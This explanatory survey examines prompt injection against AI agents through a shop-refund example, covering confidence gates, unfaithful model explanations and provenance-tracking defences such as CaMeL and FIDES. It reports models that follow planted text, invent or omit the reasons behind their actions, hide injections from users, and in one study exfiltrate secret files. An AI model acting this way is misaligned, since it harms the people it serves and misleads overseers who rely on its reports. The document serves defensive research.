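Yao and colleagues then built a gate that raised an alarm if the two phrasings disagreed or if confidence was low. On Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, it missed 99 to 100 percent of the hijacks, no better than low confidence alone. On gpt-6-luna, the two phrasings disagreed on 7 percent of the clean articles used to set the threshold, so disagreement alone exceeded the 5 percent limit. The researchers had decided beforehand to run a full test only if the gate passed a first screen, and it failed that screen.

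These checks used only the certain note. The plain note fooled Qwen3.8-Flash on 21 percent of eligible calls and gpt-6-luna on 60 percent, so it must have fooled only one of them on many articles. Checking with a second model would have caught at least those cases. Like the confidence gate, this check probably has some value against crude attacks.

### Easier and harder topics

A developer with a new task has no hijacks to test a score on, so Yao and colleagues asked whether a score selected on AG News would still rank hijacks on other tasks. They chose one score per system before sending any requests for the new tasks. The score was low confidence for three systems, and disagreement with the follow-up question for Qwen3.8-Flash and the NLI encoder.

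The easy task was to sort encyclopedia entries from DBpedia into companies, athletes, animals and films. The systems got at least 96.5 percent of the clean entries right, and the fixed scores had AUROCs between 0.85 and 1.00. The AUROCs for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash are based on only 36 and 52 hijacks, respectively.

The harder task used questions from Yahoo Answers in four easily confused categories, such as health and family. Accuracy on clean questions fell to between 71 and 77.5 percent. The fixed scores beat guessing only on the three API-served models, where AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.75, and the results failed two of the four criteria the researchers had set for a successful replication. This is likely because confidence on ambiguous questions is low even without an attack, which makes low confidence weaker evidence of one. Refund decisions are probably closer to the Yahoo questions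 than to telling athletes from films. The researchers tested only the ranking on both new tasks, and all the gate results come from AG News.

### Gates on other decisions

Hu and colleagues tested a gate on Jev with 862 questions from areas such as support, moderation and checking agents' tool use. The gate let software act on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sent the rest to a person. The attack used an automated search to refine twelve kinds of edit, and language models removed edits that changed the right answer. The researchers counted only questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack.

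Under attack, 58.7 percent of the answers still passed the confidence threshold, and 23.5 percent of those were wrong, so 13.8 percent of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action. The other 41.3 percent of answers went to a person, so the attacks also lengthened the review queue. At a threshold of 0.99, 7.9 percent of the answers that passed were still wrong, and software could handle only 37.7 percent of the requests.

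These averages include mild edits, such as reordering the options, which rarely changed Jev's answer. When the content contained direct instructions, or flawed arguments that gave no instruction, 82 to 98 percent of the answers that passed the 0.8 confidence threshold were wrong.

Yao and colleagues mention similar problems with guardrails, models that screen the input or output of other models. They cite an experiment by Azizi and colleagues in which a gate that sent 5 percent of clean traffic to review lowered the share of attacks that got through from 60.1 to 56.7 percent. They also note in their related-work section that injected text can make a guardrail's judge report a confidence below its alarm threshold.

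Detectors that only look for injected text, without making a decision about the content, can also have a high AUROC yet catch few attacks. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 47,611 examples in *From Detection to Decision*. A GPT-5.5 judge had the highest AUROC, 0.897, but caught only 8.4 percent of the attacks at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Jev caught 12.5 percent at the same false-alarm rate despite its lower AUROC of 0.871, so a developer who chose between the two by AUROC would have picked the one that caught fewer attacks at that rate.

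### Confidence in a tool call

Yao and colleagues tested classification in English with four labels. None of their systems called a tool, and no prompt told a model to ignore instructions inside an article. An agent's outputs are usually less limited to fixed options. The shop's model generates a function name, an order number, an amount and a sentence, each with its own token probabilities. The harness would have to combine these probabilities into one score.

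Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, scored tool calls in this way. They ran three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant text in tool results. For each call, they averaged two measures of uncertainty over its tokens: how improbable the chosen tokens were, and how widely the probability was spread over the alternatives. These averages ranked wrong calls above right ones about as well under prompt injection, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.82, as they did without an attack.

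However, a wrong call in this study is any call that differs from the benchmark's reference, including one with a mistaken argument unrelated to any attack. The scores may therefore detect ordinary mistakes well but hijacks poorly. Bhandari and Lingthep also didn't test an alarm threshold, and on AG News the gate missed nearly every certain-note hijack even though AUROC was in a similar range. These results don't show how many hijacked refunds a gate on token probability would stop.

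### Keeping the gate as one signal

A confidence gate may still be worth keeping. On the three API-served models, it caught between 30 and 49 percent of the plain note's hijacks and flagged about 4 percent of clean answers. The gate needs no extra query because the probabilities come with every answer. It can also catch some ordinary mistakes on difficult inputs, which low confidence has long been used to detect.

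How much a confidence threshold protects against hijacking depends largely on what happens to the answers that pass it. If the shop pays every refund that passes, an attacker only needs to add a sentence to the message telling the model to report high confidence. If each refund must also match the order record and the policy limit, a hijacked decision that passes the threshold still has to pass those checks. The threshold can then only add protection, though it also adds cases to the review queue.

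Yao and colleagues advise deployers to report the share of hijacks caught at the false-alarm rate they will use, alongside the AUROC. They also advise testing with injected text that claims certainty, both handwritten and found by search, and with labelled hijacks from the deployment task where deployers can collect them, because a score that works on one task may not work on another. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) likewise recommends validation on each task, since training a decision model like Jev for good calibration does not guarantee good calibration on new data.

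*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) warns that an untested uncertainty score for agents could create false assurance. Some of the scores it evaluated indicated the opposite of what they should have, and all of them used finished runs, so the results don't show whether a score could stop a harmful action in time.

The shop could run such a test before it turns the gate on. It would first replay ordinary customer messages to set the threshold. Then it would send two sets of test messages with injected refund requests, one plain and one that also claims certainty, and count the refunds that pass. A few hundred ordinary messages would be better than 100, because with 100 the threshold would depend on the four or five strangest messages.

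## Can injected text change the reasons a model gives?

When a refund goes to review, staff read the reason the model wrote next to it. For the kettle, the model wrote "Item arrived damaged", although the customer had complained only about a late delivery. But a misleading reason doesn't prove that someone attacked the model, because models often leave out what influenced them even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

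### Testing an explanation with a hint

Nobody can simply read off a model which factors produced its decision, so to test whether an explanation is faithful to them, researchers usually add a factor of their own. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is

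acknowledgement rate = explanations that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed

The problem predates today's reasoning models. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models gave biased answers while their written reasoning left out the bias, as *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Lanham and colleagues found the same year that models sometimes did not use their own reasoning when they gave the final answer.

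Users of newer models may see only the answer and not the thinking that the model writes before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checked both texts in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer leaves it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking leaves it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The thinking mentioned the hint in almost 88 percent of cases, but the answer mentioned it in only 33 percent. A short reason field is probably more like the answer, because the model writes it for a reader after it has done its thinking. The figure for thinking may overstate how often the model admits the hint's influence, since it relies on keywords and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

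The result depends heavily on how the explanations are judged. In *Lie to Me* (2026), another test of reasoning models, a Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7 percent of explanations faithful, while a mix of keyword rules and a locally run model rated 82.6 percent faithful. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, so these tests are better for comparing models than for estimating how often any one model's explanations are faithful.

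Hao and colleagues had three open models make lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose 50 lists on which one item almost always appears. They then inserted a sentence into the model's own thinking that gave a reason to leave that item out. The item had appeared in over 99 percent of the lists, but after the insertion it appeared in between 7 and 44 percent, depending on the model and the sentence. When asked why the item was missing, the models often gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

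| Model | Admits a plausible planted reason | Admits an extreme planted reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |

The extreme reasons expressed hatred of humans. All three models disclosed these less often than the plausible ones, even though a reviewer would most want to know about them. But an attacker's text normally reaches an agent through a message or a tool result, and a model may disclose that kind of influence more readily. In a small side test, Hao and colleagues put the same sentence in the user's message, and the models attributed the omission to the user's request.

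### Three ways to spoil a reason

Injected text adds an influence that the model should ignore, and the reason the model gives can then go wrong in three ways. In each version of the kettle refund below, the customer gets $60 because of the injected text, although shop policy allows only $5.

| Type of reason | What the model writes | What staff find if they check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplied: the planted text states the reason and the model copies it | "Item arrived damaged" | The customer's visible complaint mentions only a delay |
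| Invented: the planted text asks only for the money and the model makes up a justification | "Full refund to keep a valued customer" | Nothing in the records contradicts it |
| Incomplete: the reason is true but leaves out the planted text | "Item arrived two days late" | The delay is real, but it justifies only $5 |

A reason supplied by injected text can be faithful. If the model treated a planted claim about damage as true, "Item arrived damaged" names what led to the refund. But the reason is false, and it doesn't show staff that the claim came from text meant only for the model. So even if a model's reasons were always faithful, that would not make them safe to rely on.

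An incomplete reason is the hardest kind to catch by checking facts, because everything in it is true. Staff would have to notice that it doesn't support the amount.

### Supplied and invented reasons

An injected reason can change a model's decision as well as its explanation. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), an agent with command-line access read web pages containing planted text. One version of the text only told the agent to send secret files to an outside server. The other added a paragraph that imitated the model's reasoning and justified the transfer. The user had warned the agent about injections. The agent at first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but the forged reasoning overrode this objection.

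The copied reason can also sound like ordinary problem-solving. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 was collecting customer reviews from a website and met planted text disguised as an administrators' notice about new terms and conditions. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had to accept the terms to see the full reviews, then clicked the attacker's button. Someone who read only that explanation would have had little reason to object. The same model resisted a differently framed injection on a related task.

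Invented reasons are easiest to see in a hiring experiment from *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026). Two versions of the Qwen 3 30B model, one standard and one trained to reason at length, each recommended one of three applicants for a data science job. Without an attack, both chose the applicant with a doctorate in computational linguistics. Wirth then hid text in the CV of a business graduate who had worked only as a supermarket cashier. The hidden text contained instructions to choose him and portray the others badly, but no arguments.

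Both versions followed the injected instruction. The standard model wrote that the applicant had engaged with Python, which was not on his CV, so a recruiter could have caught the lie. The reasoning model wrote that a native German speaker would fit in best because the job was in Mannheim. The location was correct, but the conclusion was a matter of opinion. The model's reasoning included an explicit plan to make the applicant look good, but there was no sign of this plan in the finished letter. Wirth didn't measure how often this happens, and both versions belong to the same model family.

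A model can even invent events in the conversation. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an example in which a user asked a small model for a haiku about a quark. The researchers had planted the concept of an antibiotic, apparently in the model's internal state rather than its input. In its thinking, the model claimed that the user had corrected the topic to antibiotics, which never happened. If planted text had the same effect at the shop, the model's reason might be "Customer changed the request to a full refund". Staff could disprove this by checking the message log.

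### Reviews of scientific papers

Studies of AI systems that review scientific papers measure changes in written reasons on a larger scale, because a review lists strengths and weaknesses alongside its score. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, from May 2026, tested 12 models on 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Each model filled in a fixed form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, a rating and its confidence. The researchers then began each paper with one instruction to write a positive review, altering the font so that people saw harmless text while software extracted the instruction.

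The table below covers papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10 without the attack. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of these papers whose rating rose with the attack, and the second is the percentage whose review listed fewer negative points.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 / 36 | 92 / 21 | 26 / 22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 / 25 | 59 / 33 | 12 / 28 |
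| GPT-5-mini | 20 / 34 | 10 / 37 | 14 / 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 / 30 | 8 / 33 | 7 / 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22 / 35 | 8 / 33 | 9 / 38 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77 / 50 | 76 / 33 | 75 / 42 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74 / 50 | 73 / 31 | 74 / 41 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 79 / 50 | 74 / 31 | 76 / 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 38 | 13 / 41 | 9 / 40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45 / 35 | 46 / 27 | 29 / 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78 / 26 | 53 / 26 | 36 / 36 |

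The table leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which rated only about 38 papers below 8 across all three conferences. The attack raised the ratings of 94 percent of the NeurIPS papers that GPT-4o-mini had rated low to 8 or more, compared with 0.3 percent of those that GPT-5.4 had rated low.

The evidence on negative points is weaker. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept its ratings but listed fewer negative points on about 40 percent of papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* takes this to mean that injected text can soften a review without changing its score. But the number of points can also change by chance when the input changes. If a third of reviews kept the same number and the rest were as likely to gain points as to lose them, a third would have fewer. Most of the figures in the table are close to a third. The researchers counted only decreases and did not compare two reviews of the same unaltered paper, so the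 size of the real effect is unclear.

Another test on Gemini-3-Flash also suggests that the number of negative points has little to do with the attack's strength. Moving the planted text from the top of the paper to the end increased the share of raised ratings from 73 to 91 percent, but the share of reviews with fewer negative points stayed at about 30 percent. Even when the text asked the model to leave out negatives, only 37 percent of reviews had fewer. However, counting negative points would miss criticism that became milder, so the reviews may have changed more than these figures show.

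In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 ICLR 2024 submissions, with and without planted text that praised or condemned the paper, and compared the arguments in the reviews. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 54 percent of the papers without planted text, 100 percent with the praise and none with the condemnation. The planted text had little effect on the models' summaries of the papers, but it measurably shifted the meaning of the strengths and weaknesses they listed. An accurate summary of a case is therefore not good evidence that the argument built on it is sound.

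Three of the models Keuper tested, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, barely reacted to the planted text. They recommended between 5 and 17 percent of papers whichever instructions were planted. But they also gave ratings that don't exist on the form in 56 to 70 percent of their reviews. They may have resisted the attack only because they were bad at following instructions in general, and that kind of resistance wouldn't help a shop that needs valid refund calls.

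A smaller study provides little evidence about the reasons models give. In their paper *ChatGPT*, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in 20 manuscripts, which three commercial chat systems mostly rated "Weak Accept". They don't report ratings for the same manuscripts without the instructions, so the results don't show how much difference the instructions made.

### Does the agent mention the injection?

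Researchers have also checked whether agents disclose an injection in their final message to the user. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, call a successful attack covert if that message gives no sign of it and overt if it does. They compared 2,087 successful attacks on agents doing tasks such as banking. In 71 percent of the overt cases, the agent answered the user right after carrying out the attacker's task, while in 68 percent of the covert cases it went back to the user's task first.

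Lee and colleagues think this happens because the final message tends to summarise whatever the agent did last. The model needn't be trying to hide anything. At the shop, an agent that pays $60 and then looks up a delivery date may tell the customer only about the date. A `reason` field is attached to the refund itself, so the agent can't omit the payment just by moving on to another task, but it can still omit the text that led to the payment.

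Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, examined the reasoning just before a tool call or reply. They took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read planted text during banking and travel tasks. GPT-5.4 then read the model's reasoning and action and put each turn into one of three groups:

- In 30.9 percent, the reasoning did not mention any risk or conflict with the user's task. This includes 26 turns with no reasoning at all.
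- In 47.0 percent, the reasoning recognised a risk, but the model did not defend itself successfully.
- In 22.1 percent, the reasoning rejected the planted text and the action did nothing to help the attacker.

These figures cover all the turns, including those where the attack eventually failed, so they don't show how often a hijacked agent mentions the injection. The turns may also be easier than average, since in every one a separate detector had already found signs of the planted text in the model's internal state. Qwen3-8B is also a small model from 2025. In the wider experiments, it carried out the attacker's task in 24.1 percent of runs with an injection, compared with 0.4 percent for the much larger GLM-5.2.

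Dong and colleagues then inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the detector raised an alarm. This cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2 to 2.9 percent on a set of difficult tasks. In one of the remaining failures, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris. In its reasoning after the warning, the model considered opening hours and ratings, chose a restaurant and never mentioned an email. It then sent an email that the planted text had asked for. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have expected a restaurant recommendation.

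Attackers can also try to make the agent conceal the attack. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), some entrants told agents to act without informing the user. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) tested a defence that examines which instructions a model intends to follow, using some attacks designed to keep the planted instruction out of the model's plan and reasoning. The standard attack texts that Dong and colleagues used don't include instructions to conceal the attack, so their figures may be too optimistic about more careful attackers.

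None of these studies measures what agents write in the reason field of a tool call. The closest evidence comes from final messages, written reasoning and the text of reviews. It is unknown how often a hijacked agent would give a reason supplied by the injected text, an invented reason or an incomplete one in a field like Codex's `justification`.

### When a reason gives the attack away

Even so, there is a good case for keeping an agent's reasoning readable. In 69 percent of the turns Dong and colleagues sampled, the agent showed some recognition of a risk or conflict, but often its action failed to deal with it. Someone reading the reasoning could have stopped and investigated. When the reasoning rejected the planted text and the action was safe, the attack failed in 92.9 percent of cases. But fewer than half of the failed attacks showed this combination, so its absence was not strong evidence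 that the agent would obey the planted text.

Recorded reasoning can also help investigators find the source of an attack. *AgentTracer* (2026) reconstructs how an agent moved from one tool call to the next, and works less well without the reasoning. In an exploratory test on 45 attacks that carried over from one user session to another, it found where the planted text had entered in more than 85 percent of cases. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier, so the classifier lacks some of this information when it decides whether to approve an action, but investigators could still use a saved record afterwards.

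The finished text sometimes reveals the injection. Wirth also tried a more complicated injection, which told the model to present the weak applicant's faults, including a mediocre degree grade, as strengths. The standard model ignored the part about the grade. The reasoning model followed it, but wrote in the recommendation letter that the applicant's basic skills had been "reframed as" something better, which would probably have made a recruiter wonder who had reframed them.

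A reason that doesn't mention planted text is only weak evidence that the call wasn't steered. Suppose planted text steers 10 out of 100 refund calls, and the reasons given for the other 90 never look suspicious. If the reason fields mentioned the planted text as often as the answers in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* mentioned a hint, staff could spot about three of the ten steered calls. Seven of the remaining 97 calls would still be bad, so a clean reason would lower the risk only from 10 to about 7 percent. If staff could read the model's thinking, and it mentioned planted text as often as it mentioned hints in that paper, the risk after a clean reading would be just over 1 percent. An attacker who persuaded the model not to mention the planted text could push both figures back towards 10 percent.

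## Which fields can the system itself vouch for?

Staff who can't rely on the model's reason or its confidence still have other information about the kettle refund. The shop's database holds the order, the payment provider recorded the card used, and the carrier logged the delivery. To weigh these records against the model's claims, staff need to know who or what wrote each value and what that writer had read beforehand.

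### Who wrote each value

| Author | Examples at the shop | What the harness can confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | The customer's complaint | Which account sent it |
| Harness | The order total, the time of the call | The value, if the shop's records are right |
| Model | The amount, the confidence, the reason | That the model wrote it |
| Outside tool provider | The carrier's delivery date, a tool's description of itself | Which provider sent it |

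The harness can nearly always establish who supplied a value, but it can much less often establish whether the value is true. For example, a login shows which account sent a complaint about a kettle, but not what condition the kettle arrived in.

A value's format doesn't reliably show who or what wrote it. Text in the user's role can come from a project file, as it does in Codex. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has a field called `structuredContent` for tool results. According to the specification, the tool's server produces this data, and it is unrelated to a model's structured output, though both can be records with named fields.

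A system-controlled field can also contain text that someone else wrote. If customers can type a delivery note into the order form, the harness will copy the note exactly from the database, but the customer still wrote it.

The user's position also varies. A coding agent normally works for its user, but the shop's user is a customer who may want money that the shop doesn't owe. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar chatbot for a furniture retailer in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, and treat the customer's message as the main route for an attack.

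### The least trusted input

Information-flow control is a method for tracking what each value in a computer system depends on. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), traces it back to work by Dorothy Denning in 1976. Its rule for trust is that a value is only as trustworthy as the least trusted input that could have influenced it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the rule with two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the value *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is

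ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), where T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

A language model's inputs are everything in the conversation. Nobody can reliably tell which sentences affected a particular word of the output, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a model's reply the combined label of all the messages and tool descriptions it received. Before the kettle refund, the model had read the shop's instructions (T), the order record (T) and the customer's message (U). Since T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U, the whole call is untrusted, including the 0.96 and "Item arrived damaged".

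The schema doesn't change this result. It restricts which values the model may write, but the customer's message is still one of the inputs. Token probability gets the same label because it depends on the same inputs.

An untrusted label means only that planted text could have influenced the value. The order number in the call is probably right, and so are most reasons given for honest customers' refunds. Researchers have looked for ways to label fewer values untrusted. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages mattered to a reply, then regenerates the reply from only those messages. The new reply can carry a more trusted label because the model did not see the other messages when generating it.

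A reason the model writes can also be trusted in this sense if the model writes it early enough. For example, the shop's model could write "Check the order and pay what the policy allows" before it reads any complaint. No customer could have influenced that sentence, but it can't explain why this customer should get $60.

### How CaMeL keeps track of sources

If the model wrote the provenance labels, planted text could change them, as it could the other fields the model writes. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, has ordinary software keep the labels instead. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL splits the agent's work between two language models. A planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a Python program to carry out the task. A quarantined model reads untrusted text when the program needs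 it, but can't call tools.

CaMeL's designers assumed that the user's request is trustworthy, so the shop would have to supply the request itself and treat the customer's message as data. The planner might then write this program:

```
order = get_order(session.order_id)
complaint = ask_reader(message, options=["late", "damaged", "other"])

if complaint == "damaged":
    refund(order.id, order.total)
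elif complaint == "late":
    refund(order.id, LATE_LIMIT)
else:
    send_to_staff(order.id)
```

The software that runs the program works through it in order:

1. It fetches the order and labels the result as coming from the shop's records.
2. It gives the message to the quarantined model and labels the answer as coming from the customer's text. The planner never sees this answer.
3. When it reaches a tool call, it looks up where the arguments came from and checks them against a security policy for that tool. It then runs the call or blocks it.

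CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, record a value's origin and who may receive it, according to Girrens and Wang (2026) in *SPA*. The shop could write a policy requiring the refund amount to come from the order record or the policy file. But as Girrens and Wang point out, the protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

The program already exists when the quarantined model reads the message, so planted text can't add a second refund or call a tool that the planner left out. This separation gives much of the protection even without security policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies, using five models on tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent.

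The remaining weakness in that test was that a value can lose its untrusted label when one agent passes it to another, because the receiving agent treats the request as it would a user's. Peters-Gill and colleagues added a separate channel for untrusted values, which keeps the labels attached, and measured an attack success rate of 0.0 percent. Agents completed fewer tasks with the extra channel, though the reduction was modest with the strongest models.

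### How FIDES labels a conversation

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop. The model still chooses one tool call at a time, and the harness maintains a label for the conversation as a whole:

1. When a tool returns a result, the harness compares the label of each part with the label of the conversation.
2. If a part is less trusted, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The conversation stays trusted.
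3. The model can use the variable's name as an argument in a later call. The harness fills in the stored value, which keeps its own label.
4. If the model needs to read the value, it can ask a separate model about it or open the variable. Opening it makes the conversation untrusted from then on.
5. Before each call, the harness checks the labels against a policy. For a payment, the policy might require a trusted conversation.

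A policy can set different rules for different arguments. When the agent sends a message, for instance, the policy might require the recipient to come from a trusted source but allow the text to come from a web page.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, using GPT-4o and an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

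The zero depends on how the researchers labelled data and counted attacks. They labelled as untrusted exactly those data fields that at least one AgentDojo attack targets, and a shop has no such list. They also excluded successful attacks that only changed the text of a message, without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. That exclusion makes sense for a study of unauthorised actions, but a false reason given for a refund is also only changed text, so the result doesn't show that FIDES would protect explanations.

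### The cost in completed tasks

With the checks on, both agents stopped every attack, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
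| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The simple average over the four groups falls from 84 percent for the unprotected agent to 50 percent for FIDES. A better model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of the loss, raising FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably handle the variables better still.

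However, some of the blocked tasks will probably fail under such a policy whichever model is used. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. If the file is untrusted, the policy blocks the resulting payment even when the file is harmless. Refunds have the same problem because the right amount depends on what the customer says went wrong.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, enforces trust rules more strictly and checks a complete plan before running any tool. It reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0.0 percent, but turning the rules on also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the CaMeL and FIDES papers, put the loss for this kind of defence at up to 30 percent.

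They also argue that such comparisons are unfair because the protected agent must finish without help, while the unprotected one carries out every action as though a person had approved it. In practice, agents such as Codex stop and ask before many actions. If an agent with labels asks only when a call breaks the policy, it may need fewer approvals than one that asks before every consequential action. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss in completed tasks. Prudentia, an agent by Kolluri and colleagues that plans around the labels, cut them by a factor of up to 1.9. These counts assume that the reviewer approves every request and that nobody is attacking the agent.

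Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. This makes the user responsible for the label. If the email contains text that the model can read but the user can't see, the user will have vouched for that text too.

Labels can cautiously follow every possible influence, or follow only direct copying and miss some influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested this on 400 scenarios in which untrusted content might or might not have reached a sensitive action. FIDES scored 0.522 and the researchers' own tool, NeuroTaint, scored 0.928 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. But the researchers also built the benchmark, and NeuroTaint examines records after a run has finished, so it could help explain a bad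 refund but not stop it.

### A typed answer from a separate model

In the shop's program, the quarantined model may answer only "late", "damaged" or "other". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend such limits wherever a model with tools has to act on untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns a value of a fixed type, such as a number, a yes or no, or an item from a list. An instruction planted in the text can't reach the model with tools through a yes-or-no answer.

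FIDES can account for this restriction by adding the type of an answer to its label. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit and a choice among the shop's three options at most about 1.6. A sentence has no such limit, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no to affect a payment while blocking an untrusted sentence. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results above don't measure how much typed answers help.

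Even a one-bit answer can approve a refund. If planted text gets the quarantined model to answer "damaged" instead of "late", the program pays $60 instead of $5, even though the answer has the right type and the program does what the planner intended. A reported confidence is also a typed value. With two decimals, it has 101 possible values, which is too few to hide an instruction in, but planted text could still get the model to report a high value such as 0.96.

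Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give several cases where a field's value can still be false. An agent that collects invoices can use a separate model to check whether each file is an invoice, but a malicious file can cause that model to mark it as one. A system that ranks job applicants can reduce each CV to fields such as years of experience, but a CV can still inflate the number. They note that an attacker could often get the same result by submitting a real invoice or a very good CV. Processing each CV separately does limit the damage, because one CV can no longer discredit the others.

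At the shop, too, a customer could lie and write that the kettle arrived damaged. With typed answers, a prompt injection can do roughly as much as an ordinary lie. Shops can already deal with such lies by asking for a photo or the return of the item, or by sending the claim to staff.

A policy that checks where arguments come from may miss this kind of lie. In the shop's program, both possible amounts come from trusted records, and only the choice between them depends on the customer's text. Such a policy would trace the $60 to the order record and approve the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that operate a computer screen, where planted content can make a sound plan take the wrong branch. SPA therefore labels a call as untrusted if the decision to make it depended on untrusted data. The shop's program would fail that check on every refund,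 including legitimate ones.

A better program would have the harness calculate the delay from the promised and actual delivery dates, instead of having the model infer it from the complaint. Only the damage claim would then rely on the customer's account.

### What a tool says about itself

Outside tool providers also send descriptions that a client, the agent's side of the connection, may use to decide whether to ask for approval. In MCP, a server offers tools and can attach annotations to them. The four hints in the table are true-or-false values that describe a tool's behaviour, and each has a default for tools that omit it.

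| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client may skip if the value differs from the default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Asking for confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | A warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Caution about automatic retries |
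| `openWorldHint` | It deals with things outside a closed system | True | Extra checks on what the tool returns |

All four defaults are cautious. A client that respects them assumes that a tool without annotations can change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and may bring in outside content, so any hint that changes a default can only make the client less careful. A dishonest provider gains nothing by leaving the hints out, but may get a confirmation skipped by claiming that a tool is read-only.

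For this reason, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification says that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK*, a developer kit, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. It warns that even `title`, the tool's display name, may be misleading.

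A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog recounts how this rule came about. When contributors first discussed the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even `title`. The specification instead calls every annotation a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

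The post suggests that if a company runs its own servers, its clients can skip confirmation for tools marked read-only and ask before running destructive ones. Hints can also feed into rules, such as one that blocks tools that contact outside systems after the agent has read private data. Hints from a server found on the internet are "informational at best". According to the post, most clients don't yet distinguish between these two kinds of server, and treat a user's decision to install a server as enough reason to trust it. No client showed the annotations in its approval prompts.

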